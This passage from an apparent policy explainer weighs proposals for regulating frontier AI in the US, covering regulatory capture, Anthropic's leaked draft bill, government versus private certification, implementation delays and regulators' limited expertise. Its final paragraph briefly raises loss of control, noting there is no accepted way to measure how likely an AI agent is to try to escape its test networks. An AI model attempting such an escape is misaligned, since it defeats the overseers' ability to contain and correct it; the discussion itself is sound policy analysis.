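None of the proposals includes a figure like 1 in 1,000. They mostly change who interprets words such as "acceptable" and what happens if nobody can prove anything. A licensing law could leave companies guessing, much as the administration's current practice does, unless the regulator published its reasons.

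### Capture, delay and expertise

Companies may shape such rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Requiring approval before release could favour the largest developers, since a trial with hundreds of novices costs a small company as much as a large one. The large developers' interest in such a rule is a reason to examine which companies could afford to comply, though it does not make the plan wrong.

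Capture can also produce weak rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model that posed a risk of roughly the kind of catastrophe the state laws define. But Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

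Advocacy groups want to limit companies' influence by having officials set the standards. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and its allies asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government. In August, ARI (2026) had proposed that officials revise the standards on a fixed cycle and eventually assign some of the auditors, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. A judge would promptly review emergency orders.

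Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the opposite balance. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies might attract experts whom the government could not hire. But if a certifier wrongly approved Birch's pathogen test, this protection would remove one of Birch's main financial reasons to do better than the certificate required.

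Neither arrangement can start quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would begin almost at once. If Birch released a new model every four months, four would go on sale before the government's standards applied. Starting sooner is also risky. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that one federal proposal relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. If Congress overrode the state laws before officials had put these in place, companies could face a period with no working rules. The three current bills reduce that risk by leaving stronger state laws in place.

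The lack of expertise may be the hardest objection to answer. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, the July text of the Act used a single line in its definitions to create the office that would run the whole system. The new official would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verification organisations, set rules on their conflicts of interest and decide what counts as a substantial modification to a model. A law that gave this office the last word on safety but too few staff would lead to either long delays or approvals based mostly on what companies told it.

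Officials are better prepared to regulate biological dangers than loss of control. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and experts in biological and nuclear weapons that no company can match. OpenAI has an interest in a single federal regulator, but the point is sound. Government biologists could plausibly design the pathogen trial and defend a limit on its result. For loss of control, the Institute for Security and Technology lists even basic metrics among the things still to be invented. Officials could soon set requirements for the networks in which companies test their agents, but they have no accepted way to measure how likely an agent is to try to escape.
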